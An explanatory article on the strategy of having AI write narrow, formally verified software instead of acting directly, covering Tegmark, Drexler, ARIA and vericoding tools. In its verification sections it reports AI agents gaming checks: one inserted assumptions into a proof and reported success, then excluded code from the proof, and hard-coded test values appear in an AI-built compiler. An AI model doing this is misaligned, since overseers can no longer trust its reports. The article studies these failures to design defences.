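# Using AI to write auditable narrow software instead of acting directly, as a safety strategy

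## What the strategy is and the ideas it relies on

Having AI write auditable narrow software is a proposed safety strategy for getting useful work out of powerful AI systems without having them do the work directly. An organisation with a strong general AI can use it on a task in three ways. It can let the AI carry out the task each time, making decisions as it runs, which is called direct action. It can ask the AI for advice and leave the decision to a person. Or it can have the AI write a program, which the organisation checks and then uses to do the task. The strategy favours the third option wherever a program will do. The general AI then serves only as the builder AI and has no part in the task once the software is running.

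Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, wants people to use the most powerful neural networks of the future as a source of algorithms and knowledge for software they can trust. In his analogy, if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, his colleagues would ask him to code it and would then verify the code, instead of sending him up to steer.

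A finished program can run at machine speed without a human in the loop. People do their part earlier, when they decide what the program must do and check that it does it. When an AI only gives advice, a person has to settle every case, and the work goes at that person's pace. If the strategy also needed a person to approve every decision, direct action would win out simply because it is faster. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Ammann hopes for AI that people can trust in areas where a human now has to oversee every step.

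A related term is tool AI, meaning AI that gives answers or performs bounded functions under human direction, without pursuing goals of its own. Both an adviser and a narrow program can fit that description.

### Networks and programs

Today's general AI systems are neural networks. A neural network computes its output from an input using a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs score well. Nobody writes down the rules the network ends up following, and researchers can only partly recover them from the weights. An explicit program, by contrast, is software whose behaviour comes from readable code. For example, one line might reject an invoice if its amount is larger than the amount on the order, and a programmer who didn't write that line can see what it does.

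Eric Drexler's talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence". People call a child intelligent because the child can learn, and an expert intelligent because the expert performs well. In principle, an expert could stop learning and keep the expertise. Machine learning similarly separates the process that learns from the software that people then apply. Deploying a network that has stopped learning is not enough for the strategy, because a general model with frozen weights can still draft a contract or write an attack script if given the right input. The strategy instead uses narrow programs, such as one that only approves invoices and has no code for either task.

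"Narrow" here means that the software is built for one bounded task and cannot take on others when deployed. Narrow software is not always explicit. For example, a small network that recognises handwritten digits is narrow, but nobody can read its rules. Explicit code can also be broad, as in a spreadsheet application that will calculate nearly anything its users ask.

Software is auditable if someone who did not build it can inspect it without having to trust the builder. Readable code helps, but there can be too much of it. De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that a team of Anthropic's AI agents produced in two weeks for under $20,000. An outsider could in principle read all of it, but in practice an auditor needs help from machines to inspect software of that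 size.

The reason to prefer such software is that people can examine a fixed program before anyone relies on it, and the program that runs is the one they examined. It does not form new plans. Given the same input and the same stored records, it will do next year what it does today, and if it has a fault, an inspector can look for it in the code. A general model can do far more things, and its developers can test only a sample of them. In a situation nobody tested, it may behave differently from how it behaved in testing, which may be harmful if it can also send messages, run code or move money. A narrow program can also go wrong on untested inputs, but unless an attacker takes over the machine, it can only take the few actions its code provides for.

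### An office that pays invoices

Suppose an office must approve or refuse invoices from its suppliers. Each invoice is an electronic record that lists the supplier, invoice number, order number, amount and bank account. The office keeps a register of suppliers, a list of orders, a log of deliveries and a ledger of past payments. Its policy is to pay if the supplier and bank account match the register, the goods have arrived, the invoice is not a repeat, and the total paid on the order stays within the order's value.

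With direct action, the office gives a general model the policy in plain English and access to these records and the payment system. The model reads each invoice, looks up whatever it judges relevant, and pays or refuses. An auditor can inspect the instructions, the log of decisions and any explanations the model wrote, and can run the model on sample invoices. This gives the auditor evidence about cases the model has already handled, but the rule it will apply to the next invoice is in its weights, where the auditor can't read it. The model's explanations may not match what produced its decisions, since they are also outputs of the same network. The auditor therefore can't be sure whether the model would pay an invoice containing a note addressed to it, such as "the director has already cleared this".

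If the model only advises, it recommends a decision and gives reasons, and a clerk decides. The auditor can then compare the record of the clerk's decision with the record of the model's recommendation, and can question the clerk. How much this helps depends on how carefully the clerk reviews the recommendations. De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on accepting all of an AI's code changes without reading them, and argues that people stop reviewing carefully once AI output is good enough most of the time. A clerk who agrees with 500 recommendations in a row may have stopped reading them too, in which case the model is in effect making the decisions.

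Under the strategy, the builder AI writes an approval program once. The office has it checked, installs it, and uses the builder AI again only when the policy changes. The auditor can read the rule before the program applies it, test the program on invented invoices, including absurd ones, and confirm that the installed copy is identical to the one they reviewed. A note to the program in an invoice has no effect because no line of code acts on notes. The auditor still has to determine whether the code does what the policy requires in every case, including cases nobody thought to test.

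### Specifications, tests and proofs

Settling that takes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. One clause for the invoice office might be that, for every invoice and every possible state of the ledger, if the program approves the invoice, then

amount already paid on the order + amount of this invoice ≤ value of the order.

Prohibitions like this are not enough, since a program that rejects every invoice satisfies all of them. The specification must also require the program to approve any invoice that meets every condition of the policy.

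A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. Suppose the builder AI mistakenly writes a program that compares each invoice with the full value of the order and ignores earlier payments. A thousand tests with one invoice per order will all pass. But if a supplier with a £10,000 order sends two invoices for £6,000 each, the office will pay £12,000. Testing would catch the mistake only if someone thought to try multiple invoices that together exceed the value of the order.

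Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets its specification for every input the proof covers. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that the proof holds even in edge cases nobody thought to test. An attempt to verify the faulty invoice program would fail, because the program violates the clause above. De Moura gives a harder example, in which an AI rewrites a library for encrypted connections and the new code takes very slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. An eavesdropper who timed the code could learn something about the key. The code passes every functional test, but an attempt to prove that its running time never depends on the key would fail at once.

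Tests have another weakness when an AI writes the code, because the AI may write code just to pass them. De Moura reports that the 100,000-line compiler contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite and will not generalise. He grants that better testing, with large numbers of generated inputs, would probably have caught this, and he regards testing and proof as complementary. He also claims that a proof cannot be gamed. That seems right for the properties in the specification, but the proof guarantees nothing about properties the specification omits.

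A proof guarantees a program's behavior only for the inputs its theorem covers. In an experiment de Moura describes, an AI agent proved that its version of a widely used compression library always restores the original data, at every compression level, but only for data smaller than about a billion bytes.

A proof about real software can be far too long for a person to read, so the auditor relies on a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Tegmark compares the proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize. Finding the code and its proof may take a very capable AI, but he says checking the proof takes 300 lines of Python. De Moura, who develops the proof system Lean, says a suitable checker takes a few thousand lines. Either is short enough for a specialist to read completely. Drexler concludes in *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*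 that nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the checker rejects bad proofs. De Moura adds that the checker should come from someone other than the AI's vendor, so that the vendor isn't checking its own work.

Tegmark calls the procedure vericoding. A human writes the specification, an AI writes both the code and the proof that the code meets it, and the checker accepts or rejects the result.

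The trusted base is everything that has to be correct for an accepted proof's guarantee to hold. It includes the checker, the compiler that turns the verified code into machine instructions, the hardware, and the stated assumptions. *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* points out that hardware is physical as well as logical. Memory cells leak charge, the RowHammer attack exploits such effects, and someone could tamper with a chip during manufacture. In the invoice office, the weakest assumption is probably that the delivery log is accurate. If a warehouse worker records goods that never came, the program will approve the invoice even though the proof is still valid.

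Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that people will need to audit those with particular care. Specifications also contain choices that no proof can make. For example, someone has to decide whether the office pays an invoice that is two pence over. De Moura argues that a public specification at least lets others see and contest such choices.

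### How much software AI now writes

Until recently all this would have been far too expensive for an invoice office. *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Kleppmann's figures for seL4, the core of an operating system and a landmark of formal verification. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of code, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day for each line of code. The strategy also requires a new program for each task, where a general model needs only new instructions. It therefore depends on cheap engineering labour. Cheaper labour lowers the break-even volume, which is the number of cases after which building a program once costs less than calling a model each time.

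Writing code takes much less work with AI. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of all pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in September 2026, up from 17% in March. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) gives the total for that month. The share may be higher, since the figure leaves out agents that GitHub could not detect, but it measures proposals, not lines of code. Google said AI generated 75% of its new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, and the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes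 that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median guess was that AI had raised their output about fourfold.

These are mostly counts of ordinary code, which comes without a formal specification or proof, and checking code has not become easier as fast as writing it has. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose by less because work piled up at code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes went back for revision. Anthropic likewise expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. For the invoice office, then, a first version of the approval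 program now takes little work to write, and most of the remaining work is probably in making sure it is right.

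## The proposals and how far each would go

The proposals differ most in how much they would let general AI act directly. Under the most modest, people would use AI to rebuild software that attackers could exploit to do great harm, and anyone could still deploy general AI freely. Under others, developers should prefer narrow systems wherever those can do the job. The strictest would bar anyone from running a powerful AI system in the world without a proof that it is safe.

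### Hardening critical software

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is now among the more modest proposals. Under the plan that Ammann published in May 2026, fleets of AI agents produce code and proofs with open-source tools that the programme funds, and people audit the specifications. The products are mostly software with proofs attached. The plan forbids nothing, but it depends on AI taking over most of the proving, because the effort of proving has always grown disproportionately with the size of the system.

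Ammann starts with cybersecurity, where there is already some evidence that verified software stands up to attack. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. David Dalrymple, who directed Safeguarded AI before Ammann, had in mind as a first demonstration a verified firewall, which decides which network traffic to let through, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once linked their sites with dedicated wires and now use the internet, where far more people can attack them.

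ARIA then invited some teams to verify the most ambitious security-critical systems that today's AI makes possible, and others to attack verified systems. That call closed on 1 July 2026, but teams can now apply for the verification part at any time, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann expects the most important uses to come from others after that. Outside ARIA, Tegmark and his collaborators are verifying the messaging app Signal.

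Drexler would take the same method further. In *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* he suggests that AI could replace existing software from the bottom up, starting with the processor's operations and ending with what the user sees. Developers wouldn't have to reproduce the quirks of the old components, because they would be replacing those too. He thinks this is feasible partly because much of the specification needs no new decisions. Nearly everyone wants a program not to crash, hang or let an intruder tamper with its data, and users of an existing system already know roughly what it should do. New functions take more work, since people first have to find out what they want. AI can help them explore the options, but where a mistake would do great harm, as in aircraft controls, Drexler wants institutions to deliberate formally before they settle on a specification.

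He also describes a way to use an unverified AI. Suppose an agency wants to search its repository of sensitive personal records for signs of threats. The AI may search the records freely, but it can act only by passing specific pieces of evidence to a reporting program that verifiably follows the privacy rules. The AI may still pick the wrong evidence, but the arrangement limits what can leave the repository. How good that limit is depends on how well the privacy rules cover the ways an AI could smuggle information out in a permitted report.

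None of this requires anyone to give up agents, so the argument that agents will win in the market hardly weakens the case for it. A gap in a specification or a builder AI that works against its users could undermine it. Ammann lists the AI's reliability as an open question. Her approach does not require blind trust in the agents, but how much they can contribute depends on how well aligned they are, and she is unsure whether to assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. The protection is also partial. A verified firewall may keep a hostile AI agent out of a water plant, but it does not protect against an agent that the plant's owner has put in charge of the pumps.

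### Preferring narrow systems where they work

Drexler's earlier proposal is about AI development in general. In a 2019 report with the same title as his talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argues that nobody needs a single agent that rewrites itself to become more and more intelligent. Many writers had pictured advanced AI this way and had asked how anyone could control it. Drexler's reason is that AI research consists of separate tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate each of these, and research will accelerate without any one system having to modify itself.

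Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task performed for a client, and one of the services is developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants software that translates letters to patients. Development systems would discuss the request with the staff, suggest designs, build candidates, attack them in tests and hand over a finished translator. The translator may contain extensive knowledge of chemistry and history, because that improves translation, but it takes in a text, puts out a text and then stops. It contains no machinery for building other AI. Drexler writes that "stable systems build stable systems". Developers can collect data from all the copies in use, make a better version centrally and test it before release, so no copy has to change itself while it runs.

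Drexler's proposal allows agents. He expects people to want some systems that plan and act in the world, and the development services could supply those too, for bounded tasks. He thinks people can do without open-ended, self-modifying agents. If services can already provide any new capability a client asks for, such an agent adds risk and very little benefit.

Explicit code is also optional. Drexler accepts that many components will be neural networks that nobody can read, and he relies on controlling what information and computing power each component gets, what it may output, and which other systems criticise its work. Under his scheme, the invoice office could install a network trained only to approve invoices. An auditor could check what the network was connected to and how it did in tests, but its rule would be as unreadable as a general model's. Comprehensive AI Services therefore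 makes systems narrow but not necessarily auditable. Drexler made formally verified code central only in the later essay.

The scheme is safe only if the components do not collude against their users and a collection of services does not begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Drexler argues that collusion is fragile and that developers can easily disrupt it, for example by using diverse systems with opposing tasks. He is less sure that undesigned agents can be avoided and calls for more study of the problem. He also grants that cheap, powerful services would help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

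Drexler meant the proposal both as a description of how AI development already worked and as advice to keep working that way. He thought it fortunate that the two coincided, because developers adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit the direction of the field. That advantage has shrunk, because developers in 2026 put much of their effort into general models and agents built on them, and a company that follows his advice now often has to go against the trend. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an essay by a long-time reader of his, treats his work as an attempt to show people what they could build, rather than as a straight prediction or quite a prescription. Its list of questions on which Drexler says little begins with the circumstances in which people would want agents. That omission is serious because his strategy relies on people preferring narrow systems, and no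 rule stops a developer from using a general model that is cheaper or better at a task. This version of the strategy therefore depends heavily on which tasks narrow systems can do and what they cost.

Constructability, which two researchers at a French AI safety centre proposed in 2024, keeps the collection of narrow systems but would build them in plain code as far as possible. A language model would correct an error by writing a pull request, which people and other AI systems would review and test before it goes in, whereas nobody reviews the adjustments to a network's weights in ordinary training. A household robot built this way might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. Its developers could delete a dangerous skill before release, and the robot would not keep learning afterwards.

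The proposers expect to need some small neural networks at first, each for a very narrow job and shallow enough to understand. They tried this on pictures of flowers, and the resulting recogniser worked but was less accurate than a conventional network. They rely on code review, heavy testing and simulation instead of formal proof, because a proof about a robot depends on a mathematical model of the robot's surroundings, and they doubt that such models will be close enough to reality.

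They see three places the method could lead:

| Path | What happens | Proposers' view of feasibility | Proposers' view of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI services | Many limited plain-code systems work together | Very feasible | Very safe, but unstable in the very long run |
| Liberation | A model writes a more capable successor in plain code, which frees developers from deep learning | Feasible | Unsafe, though it might enable a decisive act that stabilises the world |
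| Guided meditation | People and AI gradually take an existing model apart and rebuild it as code | Very hard | Fairly safe |

Only the services path clearly ends in narrow software. Liberation would produce a general AI written in code. Readable code may reveal a system's capabilities without reducing them, and the proposers think a fully autonomous general AI is too dangerous to release even if everyone can read its code.

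Any programmer can already practice constructability on a small scale, for example by having an AI write a short text-matching rule instead of using a trained classifier. Making it a safety plan would require much more, because the AI that writes the code would itself be a powerful neural network. The proposers therefore want laboratories to keep that AI confined, and they want an international agreement to confine all powerful AI in the same way. They admit that the world does not seem to be heading in that direction.

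They also describe their reasoning as armchair work and consider their case for safety weaker than their case for feasibility. They acknowledge that the code might come to serve a subtly wrong goal, that someone might leak it, and that the method might speed up AI progress. Their working assumption is that the builder AI does not deliberately hide harmful behaviour, which is a large assumption for a plan that relies on auditing what that AI writes.

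### Deploying nothing without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would have hardware enforce compliance instead of leaving it to the laboratories. In their plan, AI first discovers algorithms and knowledge, then turns them into proof-carrying code, meaning programs that come with machine-checkable proofs. Industry adopts a global standard under which powerful chips and operating systems check the proof and block code that lacks one. People decide on the specifications with AI's help. AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker.

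Other machines would carry out similar checks. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under their plan, the design software would not design the virus without a proof that it was harmless to humans. If the terrorists got the design some other way, the DNA synthesiser would not make the virus, and the drones would not fly. The work would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them.

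Tegmark and Omohundro expect the powerful systems deployed under these rules to be mostly conventional code, because neural networks look too messy inside to verify easily. AI could write this code directly, or researchers could extract it from a trained network using tools that analyse what it has learned. Their plan also allows for a general AI made entirely of proof-carrying code, so the code would not have to be narrow. In his later talk, Tegmark emphasises controllable tool AI more, and thinks it could achieve much of what people want from superintelligence, such as curing cancer.

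They argue that this is the only path to controllable general AI, starting from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has only a finite number of states, so they reason that if there is no proof that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way and, if it is malicious, will use it.

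For an exact description of a computer, this seems right. One could in principle check every state the machine can reach, and the finished check would be a proof. But that proof may be far too long to find, so failing to find one does not show a flaw. The theorem also applies only to the description. Whether a virus spreads depends on people's bodies and behaviour, which nobody can describe exactly.

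Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without anyone having a proof of it, but they argue that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can manufacture. This is a good reason to insist on proof when an attack is likely and the system is simple enough to describe, as with the rules for logging in to a computer. It doesn't show that other safeguards would be inadequate for every other kind of system.

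The plan would also be very demanding to carry out. Governments would have to require every provider of powerful hardware to build in the checks. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this with drug regulation, where a company must satisfy appointed experts before it can sell a medicine, but here enforcement would be automatic. They ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or even $50 trillion, and put the world's annual output at $105 trillion.

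They also raise a problem of timing. An AI might have to reach roughly human-level generality before it can turn what it knows into code, and some researchers think that will be too late. Tegmark later conjectured that networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as they become more intelligent. That gives hope for the eventual result, but the ability might still come too late.

Nearly every objection to the strategy applies to a rule this strict. If a valuable task can't easily be written as a program, the authorities must either forbid AI from doing it or make an exception. If proofs are expensive, everyone has to pay for them. And a country that doesn't adopt the standard can run systems that its rivals have banned.

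### Guaranteed safety without readable code

One way to ease the first of these difficulties is to let people deploy neural networks, as long as something else provides the guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework that covers this approach and several others. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Bengio.

The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. The invoice program would need little of this, because its specification only relates inputs to outputs. A company that makes DNA to order has a harder problem, because the harm comes after the output,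 when someone uses the DNA. Its world model would have to relate molecular structures to disease. The specification would require the screening system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the verifier would check that the risk of a dangerous mistake stayed below a set limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't require the AI system to be interpretable or to be produced in any particular way. They call replacing networks with conventional verified software a complementary approach, but one that could be harder. The rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, and similarly, a readable model of the world may be easier to write than a readable program that acts skilfully in it. They leave this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain.

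The cost of allowing unreadable systems is that much more depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The system should then meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this gives about 90% after 100 steps but 37% after 1,000. These are lower bounds, and a wrong model will not always lead to harm, but a 37% guarantee is of little use to a power station operator. The framework therefore also includes monitors that look for signs of the world model failing, and a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

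The authors grade each component by how much assurance it offers. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which produces a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary testing is at levels 1 and 2. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where a verifier can stop after a limited time and report how much of the system's possible behaviour it hasn't covered.

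They would require developers above some threshold of risk to demonstrate safety, but their proposals do not depend on complete success. Secure logins, remote off switches and tamper-proof sensors would be useful even if nobody ever verified a household robot. They recommend a portfolio of methods, including tests that need few resources, because nobody knows how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive.

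### ARIA's gatekeeper and the retreat from it

ARIA originally funded Safeguarded AI to put this framework into practice. In Dalrymple's 2024 plan, a "gatekeeper" would stand between powerful AI and the world. AI models of roughly human-level ability would help experts build the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. A possibly far more capable AI would then train a controller for one job, such as balancing an electricity grid, and search for a proof that the controller was safe. A formally verified proof checker would determine whether the operator could deploy the controller.

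A sample specification in the plan compares the AI's actions with doing nothing:

P(the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 1/10,000.

Dalrymple wanted bounds of this kind to hold for every one of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, which testing alone could not show.

The deployed controller would be a neural network, possibly combined with other algorithms, that developers had trained to be easy to verify. It would be narrow, since it would only run the grid, but it would not be an explicit program. An auditor would read the world model and the specification but rely on the proof for the controller itself.

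Dalrymple hoped that this would eventually lead to an international agreement to use frontier AI only inside systems with such guarantees. He analysed the choice with a simplified game-theoretic model in which strategic players decide whether to commit to the slow, safe path. Cooperation is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, when no player gains by defecting alone. He estimated that this would require the safe path to take less than 15 years and to deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. By that estimate, verified systems could be less useful than AI acting directly, as long as they were useful enough to make the wait tolerable. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and one of the conditions is that the players come to agree that the safe path will work.

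The programme was supposed to answer three objections from sceptics: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that verified AI would not be economically competitive, and that organisations would choose mainstream AI even if verified AI worked. Dalrymple planned to answer the second with a trained controller that would beat uncertified ones in simulation, and the third with a real deployment.

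In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the main funding round for the machine learning research. Dalrymple said in ARIA's interview that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that research to the verification tools. It later dropped the planned second phase of demonstrations in physical systems too, but let first-phase projects finish. One first-phase team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

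ARIA's reason for dropping the second phase has more to do with the strategy as a whole. It had wanted the demonstrations to show a much safer way of offering AI than general-purpose chat access, on the hypothesis that developers might keep their riskiest models off the open market. ARIA concluded that the pace of progress had falsified that hypothesis. In May 2026 Ammann added that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and she redirected the programme towards making society more resilient.

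Faster progress in AI made the technical work in the 2024 plan easier, because general models learned to do much of what ARIA had meant to fund specially. But it also put those models into wide use before anyone had demonstrated the alternative. Because of the cancellations, ARIA has not run its planned comparisons between verified controllers and ordinary ones, so it has left the objection about competitiveness largely untested.

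The change of course is some evidence that governments would struggle to agree to such a rule, because the people who made it had designed the plan and wanted it to succeed. But it is one funder's judgement and does not prove that agreement is impossible. The cybersecurity work the funder chose instead needs no such agreement, since a water company can install a verified firewall whatever other countries deploy.

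## How AI produces software that can be checked

A water company that wants a verified firewall and an office that wants an invoice program would follow much the same steps. The builder AI does most of the work, and the organisation has to trust something different at each step.

| Step | Who or what does it | What the organisation has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit the requirement | Staff, with the builder AI asking questions | The staff's knowledge of their own policy |
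| Write the specification | The builder AI drafts it, and people settle the choices | Nothing yet, because people review it later |
| Generate code and proof | The builder AI | Nothing, as long as the AI cannot alter the specification or the checker |
| Run the checker | The proof checker | The checker and the computer it runs on |
| Feed errors back | A script passes the error messages to the builder AI | Nothing new |
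| Review the specification | People who did not write it, with the help of tests | Their judgement |
| Release | The organisation repeats the check, then compiles and installs the program | The compiler, the hardware and the records the program will read |

People usually repeat these steps. A failed proof may show that the specification was wrong, and then the office has to decide again what it wants.

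### From a request to a specification

The office might ask, in one sentence, for software that approves an invoice only if it is unpaid and no larger than the amount left on its purchase order. The builder AI can ask about cases the sentence leaves open, such as whether two suppliers may use the same invoice number, or whether a credit note (in effect, an invoice for a negative amount) frees up money on the order. Staff have to answer, and no tool can check that their answers are correct. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) had an AI draft specifications for existing Python libraries in ordinary English, and a person approved each draft before the AI turned it into formal language. An office could work the same way, since a manager can challenge an English sentence more easily than a formula.

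The formal version of the request is a condition on every invoice and every possible state of the ledger:

if the program approves the invoice, then the invoice is unpaid and its amount ≤ what remains on the order.

If the builder AI returns a one-line program that refuses every invoice, the checker correctly accepts the proof. The office asked for a program that never makes a bad payment, and a program that approves nothing meets that condition.

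The missing condition runs the other way:

if the invoice is unpaid and its amount ≤ what remains on the order, then the program approves the invoice.

The refusing program fails this, because it turns down an unpaid £100 invoice on an order with £10,000 left. Together the two conditions settle the decision for every invoice, but they settle some decisions wrongly. The office's policy also requires that the goods have arrived and that the supplier and bank account match the register. While the specification contained only the original condition, a careful builder could have added those checks. With both conditions in place, the program has to pay for goods that never came. The office therefore needs one definition of a valid invoice that includes every part of the policy, and the rule becomes

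the program approves the invoice if and only if the invoice is valid.

The specification must also cover what the program writes. If the program approves an invoice but does not record the payment, it will check the next invoice on that order against an outdated ledger, and the office may overspend. The specification must therefore require that an approval adds the new payment to the ledger and changes nothing else, and that a refusal leaves the ledger unchanged.

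A specification can also be impossible to meet. If the office also requires the program to approve every hospital invoice, no program can comply, because a hospital may bill for more than the order is worth, which the program must not approve. Ye and colleagues let an AI formally prove that no program can meet such a specification. They also accept proofs that several conditions conflict even though each could be met alone. Allowing these proofs revealed errors in their own material that human reviewers had missed.

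AI has been worse at writing specifications than code. VeriContest is a benchmark of about 1,000 competitive-programming problems, published in May 2026. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, working from an English description, got 92% of the programs right at the first attempt but only 48% of the specifications.

### Writing the code and the proof

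The invoice program has to add up the earlier payments on an order to find what remains. A proof that covers any number of payments uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program goes round the loop. Here the invariant could be "the running total equals the sum of the payments read so far". That is true at the start, when both are zero. It stays true each time the program reads a payment and adds it to the total, so it still holds when the program has read them all. Finding good invariants is a large part of writing such a proof.

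Tools differ in how much of the proof the AI has to write. In Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and SPARK (a restricted form of Ada), the AI adds invariants and similar annotations to the code, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the rest. In Lean, the AI writes the proof itself, with some automated help, and Lean's proof checker, the kernel, checks it.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of the process. They gave a model the specification with gaps for the code and proof. A script put the model's answer into the original file, looked for known ways to cheat and ran the checker. If anything failed, the model got the error messages and tried again, for up to five attempts on most tasks.

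*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an AI agent that wrote security software and the proofs to verify it. When a proof failed, the agent had to work out whether the code had a real bug, an annotation was missing or too weak, or the solver had reached its limit. It tried simple repairs, such as a tighter range for a number, before giving the solver more resources. Philipp, who works at a German security company, chose between options the agent proposed and reviewed its specifications, but wrote no code or proofs.

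The error messages help some models more than others. In *AlgoVeri*, a benchmark of 77 classical algorithms, repeated repair tripled Gemini 3's success rate in Dafny, while the open model GPT-OSS soon stopped improving.

An AI that writes the code and the proof together can pick code that is easy to prove correct. Ye and colleagues found five cases where an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler but less efficient one that met the same specification. An invoice office would hardly notice the slower speed, and its auditor would have less to read. If speed matters, people have to put it in the specification or test for it.

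### Why the office need not trust the AI's proof

Suppose a proof has 50 steps and ten moves look plausible at each. The AI has to find a sequence that works among 10⁵⁰ possibilities, while the checker only has to confirm that each of the 50 steps follows from what came before. AI does not search blindly, but in practice finding a proof still takes much longer than checking it. Milnes (2026) spent about 160 days with AI agents proving a textbook's algorithms correct in *APAS-VERUS*, and a notebook computer can recheck the whole collection in three and a half minutes.

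The proof checker rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it, but the office must still make sure that the AI has proved the statement it was given and that the checker is actually checking the proof.

Agents try to get round this. When Philipp's agent could not prove part of an encryption scheme, it inserted commands that told the prover to assume the missing facts, and then reported success. After he forbade this, the agent began excluding code from the proof instead. Some code belongs outside the proof, such as the code that handles network connections, so Philipp did not ban exclusions outright. He relies on written instructions and human review to keep out unjustified ones.

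*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives a subtler example. If an agent redefines "greatest element of a set" to mean merely "element of a set", the theorem looks the same but is much easier to prove. Checks can also pass by accident. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* explains that a programmer who added SPARK tasks to the benchmark made the system reject any submission for which the prover had produced no checks, because he had once made that mistake himself.

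Serbanuta and colleagues guard against such tricks by accepting a proof only if its theorem is byte-for-byte identical to the one their own software generated. The proof may use no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and it must pass again when checked from scratch in a clean copy of the project. Lwin adds a second AI, which sees the finished proof but not the first AI's working, and looks for weakened statements or circular arguments. Its approval counts only if the file it reviewed is the one in storage.

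An outside auditor can repeat the check without trusting whoever ran it first. Rechecking a Lean proof takes only the proof file, as Serbanuta and colleagues point out, whereas a pass from Verus is a solver's verdict that nobody can recheck outside Verus. Milnes estimates that a Verus result depends on about two million lines of solver, compiler and library code. Lean's kernel is far smaller but could still have a bug. The Lean project's 2026 slides recommend comparing independently written kernels, because if two of them disagree about a proof, at least one is faulty.

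### Reviewing the specification and releasing the program

Once the checker has accepted the program, people mainly need to read the specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of accepted solutions by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from their sources. The models sometimes satisfied a weak specification with a trivial program, much like a program that refuses every invoice.

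To test specifications, VeriContest provides each main problem with a set of correct cases and a set of deliberately altered ones. A good specification must accept all the correct cases and reject all the altered ones. The invoice office could do this with a few hundred past decisions, changing some approvals to refusals and some refusals to approvals. The office's original sentence would fail because it allows the program to refuse a valid invoice. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate all 1,007 specifications for their own tool and could confirm only 658 of them this way. They had an AI agent review the rest, partly by sampling, and it found none that were wrong.

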